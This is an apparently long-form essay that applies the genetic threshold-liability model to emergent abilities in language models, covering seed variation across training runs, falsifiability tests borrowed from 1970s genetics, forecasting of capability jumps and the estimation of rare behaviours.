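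The results depend on how broadly one defines a skill. When the team tried several copying prompts, a model could start to pass them at different times, and only seven of the ten largest models passed them all. The important heads for different prompts overlapped 4.7 times as much as randomly chosen heads would, though in one model the ratio was only 1.4. The models seem to use some of the same components for different copying prompts, but they don't learn to copy all at once.

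Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks so that they could control the required attention pattern. In one task, each of 16 output bits depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped, each time because the model had found the right three inputs for another output. Models trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

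When each output depended on 8 of the 16 inputs instead, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. With extra attention weight on the correct inputs, it learned the task in under 1,000. In a second task, lengthening the text made the flat stretch longer, and the same kind of help shortened it to about 100 steps.

### Learning time as liability

These results suggest that a more concrete liability for training runs is how early a run finds the attention patterns it needs, though Baherwani and colleagues don't describe them this way. The threshold is then the length of training. A run that would have needed 160,000 steps to acquire the skill lacks it when training stops at 143,000. Falconer dealt with the same problem when he extended his model to diseases that start at different ages.

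Researchers can measure this liability in the runs that succeed, and they can keep training the others to see when they learn. It also explains why incidence depends on model size without assuming that models become more "capable" of the task as they get larger. Larger models find the patterns sooner, so more of them learn the task before training ends.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that this may be because each head searches for useful patterns independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to find them. On both artificial tasks, adding heads reduced the final loss. If each head had an independent 5% chance of finding a pattern during training, 34% of runs with 8 heads would succeed, 56% with 16 heads and 81% with 32. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% would take about 22 times as many heads, whatever each head's chance of finding the pattern.

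In that calculation, incidence rises smoothly through chance alone, with no gradual build-up inside any run. As with the two circuits that Hu and colleagues proposed, the causes are not additive, because the earliest successful head determines the outcome. The real process must be more complicated, because the skills in Pythia needed several heads at once.

Changing the training data can also change when a model learns a skill. When 160-million-parameter models were trained first on artificial sequences, they tended to learn sooner how to repeat earlier words, but the artificial sequences didn't consistently help with numbered lists. There were only four seeds, but this difference between the two skills is a reason to assign a separate liability to each skill.

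### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* how the overall loss can fall smoothly, rather than in steps, even if models learn skills abruptly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many discrete units, which they call *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact or a simple procedure, and a model either has it or doesn't.

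Some quanta are useful more often than others. Suppose that the k-th most useful one helps with a share of predictions

p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1)),

where α is a positive constant, and that models learn the most useful quanta first. A model that has learned the first n still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up the shares of all the missing quanta gives

loss − floor ∝ n^(−α),

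where the floor is the loss of a model that has learned everything. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss follows a scaling law with exponent α.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia models. If their theory is right, a model must learn about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve the avoidable part of its loss. Learning one quantum would then change the overall loss too little to see in the curve, even if it transformed performance on one task.

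"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" uses an artificial example with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The predicted scaling exponents were only roughly right. For loss as a function of training time, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45, because the rarer subtasks took less extra time than expected.

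In Falconer's threshold model, a continuous liability produces a discrete outcome. The quantization model works the other way, with discrete skills producing a continuous loss, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that each skill improved smoothly.

The two models can also be combined. Many quanta could add up to a nearly continuous ability, just as many discrete genes add up to a nearly continuous liability. A model's answer could then change from wrong to right when that ability passes a threshold.

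Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a prediction *monogenic* if it depends on one quantum and *polygenic* if it depends on many. The Pythia models' loss dropped at one particular model size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes, which would make those predictions polygenic. A sharp rise in capability could then come from one decisive skill, or from several that models happen to learn at about the same scale.

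The evidence for quanta in real language models is limited. In the artificial task each subtask is either solved or not, but in Pythia the losses on individual tokens didn't form two clusters. Michaud and colleagues concede that treating learning as smooth might be simpler than assuming that most predictions depend on many hidden discrete skills.

Their basic model also assumes that all networks of the same size learn the same quanta, so the incidence of any one skill goes from 0 to 100% at a fixed size. The experiments with many seeds contradict this prediction. Michaud and colleagues had suspected that starting weights affect which quanta a network learns, and Baherwani and colleagues propose that larger models learn quanta faster on average.

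Michaud and colleagues also warned that an apparent drop at one size might be noise, since they had only one run per size. They suggested training with several seeds to see whether the average loss falls smoothly or whether gradual progress is impossible. The addition experiment suggests that these answers aren't mutually exclusive, because the average over runs can improve gradually even though individual runs either succeed or fail.

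### From small models to frontier training

Training runs form the clearest clusters in experiments with small transformers on artificial tasks and with a damaged 0.5-billion-parameter model. Larger experiments with several seeds have mixed results.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when only the starting weights changed and not the order of the data. Scores on the common-sense test HellaSwag and perplexity on Wikipedia were relatively stable. Eight runs are too few to tell reliably whether the results form two clusters or just vary widely.

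*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a spread of 1.6 points on a grammar benchmark across three ordinary training runs at 3 billion parameters. Three runs can easily miss a minority cluster, so the small spread does not rule one out. If one run in five failed to learn a skill, all three runs would still succeed about half the time.

Overall scores can also hide differences between runs in individual skills. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to provide ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, concludes that language modelling is "largely stable" across seeds, with some exceptions. Baherwani and colleagues found large differences between such runs on single prompts. Both findings can be true because differences in individual skills can average out in an overall score. If a benchmark drew equally on 1,000 unrelated skills,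 and each run had a 50% chance of learning each one, the standard deviation of its score across runs would be only 1.6 percentage points.

There is some evidence that seeds matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different runs assign to the next token. Runs first became more alike, then diverged. Late in training they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smallest. Runs agreed less on rare tokens than on common ones, so seeds probably still matter for skills that seldom appear in the training data.

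The Qwen experiment comes closest to testing an ordinary language model, but its setup differs from frontier training. All its runs shared the same lower layers, which had already been trained on a huge amount of text. Only the top of the network was randomized, and the task was to recover a lost ability from little data. In a full training run, randomness could affect many more parts of the process, but a slow run would also have much more time to catch up. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

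Nobody has published hundreds of training runs of a frontier model, and the cost makes such an experiment unlikely. For skills that a model needs constantly, the trend towards earlier learning suggests that almost every run at that scale would succeed. Rarely needed skills are harder to judge, because they could still be close to their threshold in the largest models.

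## Can the threshold model be shown wrong?

The threshold model can fit a steep rise in a benchmark score, a gradual rise, and a split of training runs into successes and failures. If no result could contradict the model, these fits would be little evidence for it. Geneticists argued over this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, and some of the tests they invented also work for language models.

### Why one curve proves nothing

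Take any curve that shows how incidence, p, changes with model size, and any link function F that rises continuously from 0 to 1. If we define

average liability = T + F⁻¹(p),

where F⁻¹ is the link function in reverse, the threshold model reproduces the curve exactly.

For example, suppose four models of increasing size score 1%, 2%, 3% and 95%. On the normal scale, their average liabilities relative to the threshold are −2.33, −2.05, −1.88 and +1.64. The threshold model fits these scores perfectly, but liability still jumps, rising by less than 0.3 at each of the first two steps and by 3.5 at the last.

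The threshold model therefore explains a jump only if liability rises smoothly, and smoothness depends on the scale. An outcome occurs when liability L exceeds the threshold T. If g is any function that always increases, g(L) > g(T) in exactly the same cases. Suppose that liability is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive models. The exponentials of these values are 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, which rise faster and faster, and taking logarithms restores the straight line. Neither change of scale affects which answers are right. However, such changes can't turn a rise into a fall, so findings about order hold on any such scale.

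Falconer chose a scale on which one person's liability is normally distributed, but *Multifactorial Models for Familial Diseases in Man* (Curnow and Smith, 1975) identifies a related assumption that can fail. The liabilities of several relatives must also be jointly normal on that scale. Testing the model therefore takes at least two connected measurements.

Incidence data can't establish that a sharp threshold exists either. *The Multifactorial Model for the Inheritance of Liability to Disease* (Curnow, 1972) shows that a cutoff with normally distributed noise is mathematically equivalent to a risk that rises gradually with liability along an S-curve. Curnow considered the gradual version more biologically plausible.

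### S-curves and phase transitions

*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, treats some abrupt jumps as *phase transitions*, sudden changes in the state of a whole system, such as water freezing. Across 12 capabilities, an S-curve with adjustable position and sharpness fitted in 47 of 48 comparisons and predicted new results four times as accurately as power laws.

The paper calls its framework falsifiable, and a score that didn't follow an S-curve would count against it. But the threshold model predicts the same shape without any phase transition. Its curve, Φ((a·log C + b − T)/σ), has its midpoint at log C = (T − b)/a and a sharpness of a/σ. Any S-curve also has an advantage over a power law in fitting scores that start near zero and level off near 100%.

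The paper's other findings also fit both explanations. The curve's position depended mostly on the complexity of the data (R² = 0.89), and its sharpness on the training dynamics (R² = 0.76). In the threshold model, more complex data could raise T, and training dynamics could change σ. Curves from different architectures also collapsed onto a single curve, which explained 94% of the variance. Curves from the threshold model would do the same if researchers shifted each one by its position and rescaled it by its sharpness, because only Φ would be left.

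Hong and Hong likewise connect the S-shaped plots in earlier studies to phase transitions. Researchers who study birth defects had seen the same shape decades earlier. In *The Multifactorial/Threshold Concept*, Fraser (1976) explains it without assuming that a harmful drug acts abruptly. If each extra dose moves average liability by the same amount, the incidence of the defect follows an S-curve.

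A collapse is better evidence when a theory fixes the rescaling in advance. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) compares learning to percolation, in which adding links to a network suddenly joins much of it into one large cluster. For transformers that learn an artificial language, the theory predicts that the transition point grows with the square root of the number of properties in the language. With four times as many properties, the transition should come after twice as many training steps. Dividing each curve's training steps by that square root should therefore line up the transitions without any further adjustment. The threshold model doesn't predict this square-root scaling, so testing for it could distinguish the two explanations, which fitting an S-shaped curve can't do.

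### The single-gene rival

Fraser quotes critics who called the threshold model "tautological" and said it offered no testable hypotheses. Most human geneticists of the 1970s preferred a simpler explanation for common diseases. They assumed that each patient's illness had a single cause, usually one mutation, according to Wray and Visscher in *Quantitative genetics of binary disease traits*.

Schizophrenia became a test case. Elston and Campbell (1970), in *Schizophrenia*, reanalysed family records that the psychiatrist Franz Kallmann had collected. They supposed that one gene has a harmful version with a frequency, q, of 5.5%. In their best fit, everyone with two copies falls ill, as do 8.1% of people with one copy and nobody without a copy. The incidence in the population is then

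q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.081 = 1.1%.

About three quarters of patients would have only one copy, so the disease would not follow the simple ratios people expect from a single gene.

| Relative of a patient | Observed incidence | Single-gene prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 69.0% | 32.5% |
| Full sibling | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Parent | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Half sibling | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Nephew or niece | 3.9% | 4.8% |

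The fit is good except for identical twins, where it is off by a factor of two. Elston and Campbell replied that published figures for identical twins vary widely, and suggested that twins might share influences before birth. They claimed only that the existing evidence for many genes supported a single gene equally well.

Curnow and Smith describe simulations that supported that claim. Researchers generated family data from one of the two models and then fitted the other. The single-gene model could usually fit data from the many-cause model, even without sampling error. The many-cause model clearly failed to fit single-gene data only when the gene almost completely determined the disease. Fraser explains that researchers usually see only the extreme tail of the liability distribution, which reveals little about the rest of it.

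The many-cause model fitted the family data for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammation of the spine, but was wrong about the causes. The disease occurs in about 4 in 1,000 people and in 4 in 100 close relatives of patients, and the model fitted these figures with a heritability of 70%. Then, in 1973, researchers found one variant of an immune-system gene in 90–95% of patients but only about 5% of healthy people. Liability was therefore not the sum of many small contributions, although nothing in the family data had indicated this. Most people with the variant stay healthy, so other causes still matter and there could still be a threshold.

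Wright had avoided the same mistake with his guinea pigs by breeding one more generation. As Fraser recounts, crosses between an extra-toed strain and a normal one at first matched the ratios for a single recessive gene. When Wright bred from the offspring of those crosses, the ratios no longer fitted, and he concluded that more than three genes were involved.

### Two thresholds on one scale

Wray and Visscher describe a test that Theodore Reich, John James and Chris Morris published in 1972. Many diseases have mild and severe forms. If both come from one liability, the severe form has a higher threshold on the same scale, and a single correlation between relatives must account for both forms.

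Suppose 5% of people have a disease, including 1% who have it severely, and siblings' liabilities have a correlation of 0.4. The thresholds are then 1.64 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Siblings of patients face these risks.

| Patient | Sibling has the disease in any form | Sibling has the severe form |
|---|---|---|
| Has any form | 19% | 5% |
| Has the severe form | 27% | 9% |

Researchers could estimate the correlation from the 19% alone, so the other figures are predictions. If the two forms had separate causes, a severe case would not raise a sibling's risk of the mild form.

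Reich and colleagues tried the method on mice exposed to urethane, a chemical that causes lung tumours. They counted each mouse's tumours and set thresholds at 11 and 18. Curnow and Smith report that the results ruled out a single gene with two versions (P < 0.005) but were compatible with the many-cause model. They caution that two genes, or one gene with several versions, could still have been responsible.

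That caution was sensible. Malkinson's *At least four genes and sex are associated with susceptibility* later reported crosses between a susceptible mouse strain and a resistant one, in which a single gene region accounted for 60% of the variation and other factors made smaller contributions. Reich's mice may have been different, but the inheritance pattern in these crosses fell between the two models.

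The one-liability model can also fail. *The transmission of schizophrenia under a multifactorial threshold model* (1983) compared definite cases with a broader group that included probable ones. The two diagnoses had similar heritabilities, 0.67 and 0.63, and were strongly related, but they did not fit a single liability distribution. Family data never settled how many genes contribute to schizophrenia. Wray and Visscher credit later genome-wide studies with unequivocal evidence that many do.

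A failed test doesn't always mean that the threshold is missing. In *An Empirical Simulation of Quasi-Continuous Inheritance Using Human Birthweight Data*, Trimble took about 400,000 birthweights and treated extreme weights as a disease. The liability was continuous, and Trimble had chosen the thresholds. Yet Curnow and Smith report that thresholds in different parts of the distribution gave significantly different correlations between relatives. Trimble could not find a transformation that made the weights normal, so the test probably failed because the model assumes a normal distribution.

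### What breeding zebrafish added

The difference in liability between the two zebrafish strains, 2.6 standard deviations, is calculated from incidences of about 86% and 7%. *Selective breeding modifies mef2ca mutant incomplete penetrance* presents this difference as support for a threshold, but it is not evidence for one on its own, because any two incidences can be converted into a distance in this way.

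The better evidence comes from abnormalities that the researchers did not select for. Breeding for or against misplaced bone also changed how often the mutant fish had other skull defects. About 79% of the low-incidence strain had a fused jaw joint, as did nearly all of the high-incidence strain. On a single liability scale, an incidence of 79% puts the strain's mean 0.8 standard deviations above the threshold. Adding the shift of 2.6 gives 3.4, or an incidence above 99.9%, as observed. This is a weak check, though, because a shift of only 1.5 would have predicted 99%.

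The order of the defects is more convincing. If one liability underlies all the defects, those with the lowest thresholds should be the first to appear and the last to disappear, whatever scale we use. Fish with one copy of the mutation are normally healthy, but some of those in the high-incidence strain had a fused jaw joint or a shortened cartilage, two of the defects that breeding for low incidence had reduced least.

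One result challenges the single-liability explanation. When the researchers weakened Notch, a signalling pathway that opposes the mutated gene, most of the defects became rarer, but jaw fusion did not, even though selective breeding had reduced it. They concluded that other pathways also contribute. But almost every fish in the high-incidence strain they used had the fusion, so a drop of one standard deviation in liability would hardly have shown. Interventions on language models need the same care, because a score near 0 or 100% can hide a large underlying change.

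### Testing easy and hard questions together

For language models, easier and harder questions can serve as the mild and severe forms of a disease. If one liability determines performance on both and the noise is constant, the distance between their converted scores must stay the same as models improve. In this example, the thresholds are two standard deviations apart.

| Model | Easy questions right | Hard questions right, as predicted |
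|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 2.3% |
| Medium | 84% | 16% |
| Large | 98% | 50% |

If the large model still got only 2.3% of the hard questions right, the two groups would not share a liability on this scale. With two groups, however, someone could usually find another link function afterwards that makes the distance constant. A third group makes this much harder because the same link function has to fit every pair.

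In one version of this test, ability on easy questions predicted progress on hard ones in models of up to 1 billion parameters, which favours a shared liability. In other data, Wu and Lo found that performance on hard questions fell as models grew, while performance on easy ones rose. Stretching the measurement scale cannot reconcile these opposite trends, although a bias towards answering A may have caused part of the pattern.

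Comparing frontier models from different companies is a stricter test, and the assumption of a single liability already fails it, because the model that is best at mathematics isn't always the best at software engineering. The assumption remains plausible for similar questions and models from one family.

### Measuring the same liability twice

Curnow and Smith propose measuring a continuous trait alongside a disease, such as blood sugar in diabetes, to test whether the trait is the liability itself or an estimate of it. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the margin between the right answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers. But if there are only two options, each one token long, the margin determines the success rate of sampled answers by definition, so comparing the two can't test the threshold model.

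Longer answers allow a real test, which counts correct digits instead of tumours. For additions with five-digit answers, researchers could set one threshold at four correct digits and another at five, then check whether liability grows by the same amount on both measures. Suppose a small and a large model both get at least four digits right 40% of the time, but the small model gets all five right 5% of the time and the large model 35%. The first measure then shows no gain, and the second shows a gain of 1.26 standard deviations. A single liability with constant noise can't produce both results. The larger model must have learned something that mainly helps with the one remaining wrong digit, such as carrying.

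A small disagreement between thresholds would be weaker evidence against the model. If the digits are independent and success on each rises from 50% to 80%, the gain is 1.52 when measured at the four-digit threshold and 1.42 at the five-digit one. Scores would have to be very precise to distinguish this case from a single normal liability.

Nobody seems to have published the digit comparison, although it requires only a new analysis of ordinary arithmetic answers. METR's 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, which provides a looser check, but the two are not independent because they come from the same fitted curves.

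### Combining two interventions

Fraser gives a two-drug example that would be a demanding test of the model. Each drug alone moves the average liability of embryos from 3 standard deviations below the threshold to 1.5 below, which raises the incidence of a defect from about 0.1% to 7% (Fraser gives 5%). Together they bring the average to the threshold, and half the embryos have the defect. The drugs' effects on liability simply add, although someone who looked only at the percentages would think the drugs reinforce each other.

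Researchers could run the same experiment with a language model by improving the training data, lengthening the training, and then doing both. If each change alone raised success from 0.1% to 7%, the combined result would depend on whether the gains add in the success rate or in the underlying liability.

| What adds up | Success with both changes |
|---|---|
| The percentages themselves | 13% |
| Liability, with a Gumbel link function | 33% |
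| Liability, with a normal link function | 50% |
| Liability, with a logistic link function | 79% |

A result of 13% would count against all three versions of the threshold model. But researchers would have to choose the link function beforehand, using other data, because choosing it after seeing the result would let them explain almost any value between 33% and 79%. Machine-learning researchers often vary two ingredients at once, but none seems to have used the results to test whether liabilities are additive.

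A single intervention can also test whether several tasks share a liability. If it acts on the shared part, it should move every task by the same number of standard deviations. If it changes only one task's threshold, the other tasks should not move. Brief training on multiple-choice questions shifts the rise on MMLU to smaller amounts of compute, but a shift on one benchmark can't distinguish between these two cases. The experiment with artificial sequences is more informative, because the training helped with repeating earlier words but not consistently with numbered lists.

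### Looking for two clusters

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, an early version of the Harvard study of training runs, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade present random variation with more than one peak as an alternative to the view that thresholds create an illusion of jumps. If many small causes add up to a liability, its distribution across runs that differ only in seed should have a single peak, even when the runs' outcomes fall into two groups. Two peaks in the liability itself would suggest one decisive event, the counterpart of a major gene.

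In the addition experiments, the losses formed two clusters, but loss measures the outcome of training. A fairer test needs a quantity measured before the outcome, such as how closely an attention head follows the useful pattern halfway through training. The Pythia experiments recorded when each run learned a skill, but ten seeds per model size are too few to show reliably whether the runs form one group or two.

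Even with hundreds of seeds, the number of peaks could mislead. *Quantitative Genetics in Human Families* warns that skewed data can look like a mixture of several bell curves, and that groups with similar averages can look like a single group. Two equally large bell curves with the same spread combine into a curve with one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Fraser cites a red blood cell enzyme whose activity has a smooth distribution with one peak, even though it combines five overlapping groups that come from three versions of a single gene.

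A single peak would therefore fit both explanations, while two well-separated peaks would be evidence against many small causes. If every run had one of only two liabilities, we could still draw a threshold between them, but being above it would mean only that the run had learned the skill.

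## Can it forecast a jump or a rare behaviour?

Under the threshold model, a forecaster predicts a jump by plotting average liability against compute and extending the line until it reaches the threshold. This requires knowing how fast average liability rises, how far it is from the threshold, and how much noise there is, because more noise spreads the rise in scores over a wider range of compute. The forecaster can estimate the rate and the distance from scores only as multiples of the noise, but that is enough if the noise is the same at every scale.

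Suppose a small model answers 1 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a model with 100 times as much training compute answers 23. On the normal scale, average liability has risen from 3.09 standard deviations below the threshold to 2.00 below, a rate of 0.55 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. If that rate continues, reaching 50% will take 4,400 times the larger model's compute. One or two more right answers from the small model would greatly increase this estimate.

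| Small model's right answers out of 1,000 | Rise in liability per tenfold increase in compute | Further compute needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 4,400 times |
| 2 | 0.44 | 33,000 times |
| 3 | 0.38 | 200,000 times |

If the small model's true success rate is 0.2%, these three results occur by chance 27%, 27% and 18% of the time, respectively. In another 14% of cases the model gets nothing right, so there is no slope to extrapolate.

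The error is so large because the slope is in an exponent. If *d* standard deviations remain and each tenfold increase in compute adds *a*, compute must grow by a factor of 10^(*d*/*a*). The same mistake matters much less close to the threshold. From a score of 31%, slopes of 0.55 and 0.38 give factors of 8 and 21. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same effect in forecasts of loss, where uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast is, on a log scale, from the models already trained.

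More test questions would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't show which link function is right. For 1 and 23 correct answers, the logistic curve gives a factor of 240 and the Gumbel curve a factor of 400,000. Two scores this low can't support a forecast of when a model will reach 50%, whichever curve is used.

### Where predictability gets lost

Loss is much easier to forecast than benchmark scores, even on multiple-choice questions. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the step in the scoring where the predictability disappears. They measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. These are their results for ARC Challenge.

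| Score on a question | Share of questions whose correlation with compute exceeds 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | about 90% |
| Probability of the right option | the same, using rank correlation |
| Its probability as a share of all the listed options | about 40% |
| Brier score | little or no further change |
| Accuracy | lower still |

Most of the loss in predictability comes when the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. If the three wrong options have 20% each, greedy decoding picks the right one, but if a single wrong option has the other 60%, greedy decoding picks that one. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the right option's probability can't distinguish these cases.

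The liability is the margin between the right option and its best rival, so a forecaster has to predict the trend in each and subtract one from the other. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by orders of magnitude. They also argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the answer only if one of them is a serious rival to the right option.

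The final drop, to accuracy, is partly a mathematical effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. If a question flips exactly once from wrong to right as compute grows, with no noise, its rank correlation with compute can't exceed 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the flip falls in the middle half of the models tested. Even a noiseless threshold would therefore look unpredictable by this measure. This effect doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, which happens before anyone applies a cutoff.

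The Brier result complicates the metric-artefact account because a continuous metric can make a jump look smooth and still be hard to forecast. Three proponents of that account also worked on this paper.

### Bringing the jump forward

If small models score zero, one remedy is to make the task easier for them until they don't. PassUntil instead looks for very rare successes, and Item Response Scaling Laws borrow information from easier questions. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained weak models briefly on the task itself. This moved the start of the rise towards weaker models, and more training examples moved it further. They described a model's score as

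score = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B,

where B is the score from guessing, A is the slope of the rise and E is the loss at which it starts. For D training examples, they let

E = k · (log D)^α + c,

with k, α and c fitted to the data. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then predicts where the rise will start without fine-tuning. A is the same for every D, so the method assumes that fine-tuning shifts the curve without changing its slope. In the threshold model, that is what happens when an intervention lowers the threshold and leaves everything else alone.

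The team fitted the formula to checkpoints that scored at or near chance, all from a 3-billion-parameter model, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted start of the jump was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. It worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model used on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

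These forecasts are useful but short-range. A fourfold warning could fall entirely within the 14-fold gap between GPT-3's two largest versions. The tolerance of 0.1 units of loss can also cover a large difference in model size. In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve the programming problems in APPS at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. That is only 0.15 units of loss beyond the 70-billion model. Checking the prediction would require training a larger model on the same data.

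A newer method reaches much further. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the model part of a worked solution, for example by hiding a random share of its words. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, H, even in models that fail without any. Apart from adjustable upper and lower limits, their formula is a logistic curve in

β₁ · log C + β₂ · H + β₃,

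where C is compute or model size. This is close to item response theory, with the hint reducing the question's difficulty. It also makes a strong assumption, that a given amount of help is worth the same multiple of compute for weak and strong models alike. The data roughly support this. On a chart of compute against help, the lines of equal accuracy run more or less parallel.

Without hints, the models in the main series scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² training operations. When they could see half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7%. In one version of the method, a stronger model that has seen the solution also influences each word of the answer. The team used that version, and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, to predict the score of a model with a thousand times more compute. The prediction was within 3 points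 of the actual 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

The main comparison leaves out families in which every model scored zero, because predicting zero is trivial. A forecaster at the frontier can't exclude them, because they don't yet know whether the next model will succeed at all. The results therefore show that the method can locate a jump that does occur, but provide much less evidence about false alarms. The method also has to reveal a correct solution, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

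Experts' solutions can help forecast a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't produce an answer. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models read these solutions and measured how well the models predicted each next token, giving more weight to informative tokens. When they used these measurements to forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, the error was roughly half that of existing methods.

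### How often the trend breaks

Successful forecasts on a few benchmarks could make forecasting look more reliable than it is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped, or had too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

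The results also depended on details of the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used similar training text but a different number of answer options. On the question-answering test CoQA, the text used to measure loss determined which of two training datasets looked better.

Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a straight-line function of a transformed loss, and they classed S-shaped rises as irregular because these are hard to extrapolate. A threshold model expects S-shaped rises, so the 39% figure is not its failure rate. Tasks on which better models do worse are a real problem for it, at least if liability is supposed to rise steadily.

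Apple researchers replied within months. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Their formula is the one behind PassUntil with compute in place of model size, so it is also the Gumbel form of the threshold model. For models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit, their predictions were off by an average of 2 points across 12 benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K. This success is evidence for the Gumbel form, although they don't present it that way. Forecasting the loss first and converting it into a score gave larger errors, because mistakes in the two steps compounded.

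But they fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, and they report that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. So the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Further improvement is often predictable once scores on a task have begun to climb, but it is harder to forecast when the climb will begin, and the Apple formula does not cover that.

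Two later papers, which share some authors, take different approaches. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found clean scaling laws for loss in models as small as 4 million parameters, provided that researchers try hundreds of training settings at each size. With only 4 settings, the law did not show up. When the team repeated the estimate with independent samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out. The paper recommends comparing designs within the tested range rather than trusting a distant extrapolation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to continue the curves instead of using a fixed formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for logistic curves. If the aim is only to forecast, a flexible method trained on many past curves may well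 beat any threshold model.

### Warning signs inside a training run

Researchers can't use forecasts based on scale to tell when a particular run will learn a skill. They need something they can measure in that run before the skill appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives an example from very small models. The skill was copying earlier text, which requires an attention head that attends to the previous token. That head usually forms before the model learns to copy.

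Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed. The step at which the previous-token head appeared almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs would learn to copy (a rank correlation of 0.98), typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only 50 steps ahead. All the runs learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so there was little variation to predict.

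A warning sign can also be wrong. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without copying, then trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The previous-token head formed in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the warning sign also required some early improvement in copying. The head is thus one contribution to the liability, and that contribution can be large while something else keeps the run below the threshold.

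### Behaviours too rare to test for

For a harmful behaviour, the worry is often a success rate that stays tiny while the number of uses becomes enormous. If a behaviour has probability p on each query, and queries are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the probability p of the behaviour is one in a million per query, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing it, but it will occur about 100 times in 100 million uses. Finding no cases in the test is weak reassurance, because p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 30,000 cases in the same 100 million uses.

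A rare behaviour can seem to appear abruptly just because the number of queries has grown, even if the model hasn't changed. If the behaviour occurs in one in a million queries, the chance of seeing it at least once rises from 10% at about 105,000 queries to 90% at 2.3 million. A company could therefore see nothing in testing, receive reports soon after release, and wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

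Safety training makes this situation more common. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many newly trained models frequently produce undesirable outputs, and that later training pushes these outputs into the tail of the distribution. In terms of the threshold model, this later training moves average liability far below the threshold, where incidence is small but not zero.

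Sampling can't measure such small probabilities directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, an output might have to pass nine levels in turn, with a one in ten chance of passing each level it reaches. Its chance of passing all nine would be one in a billion, but each step is easy to estimate.

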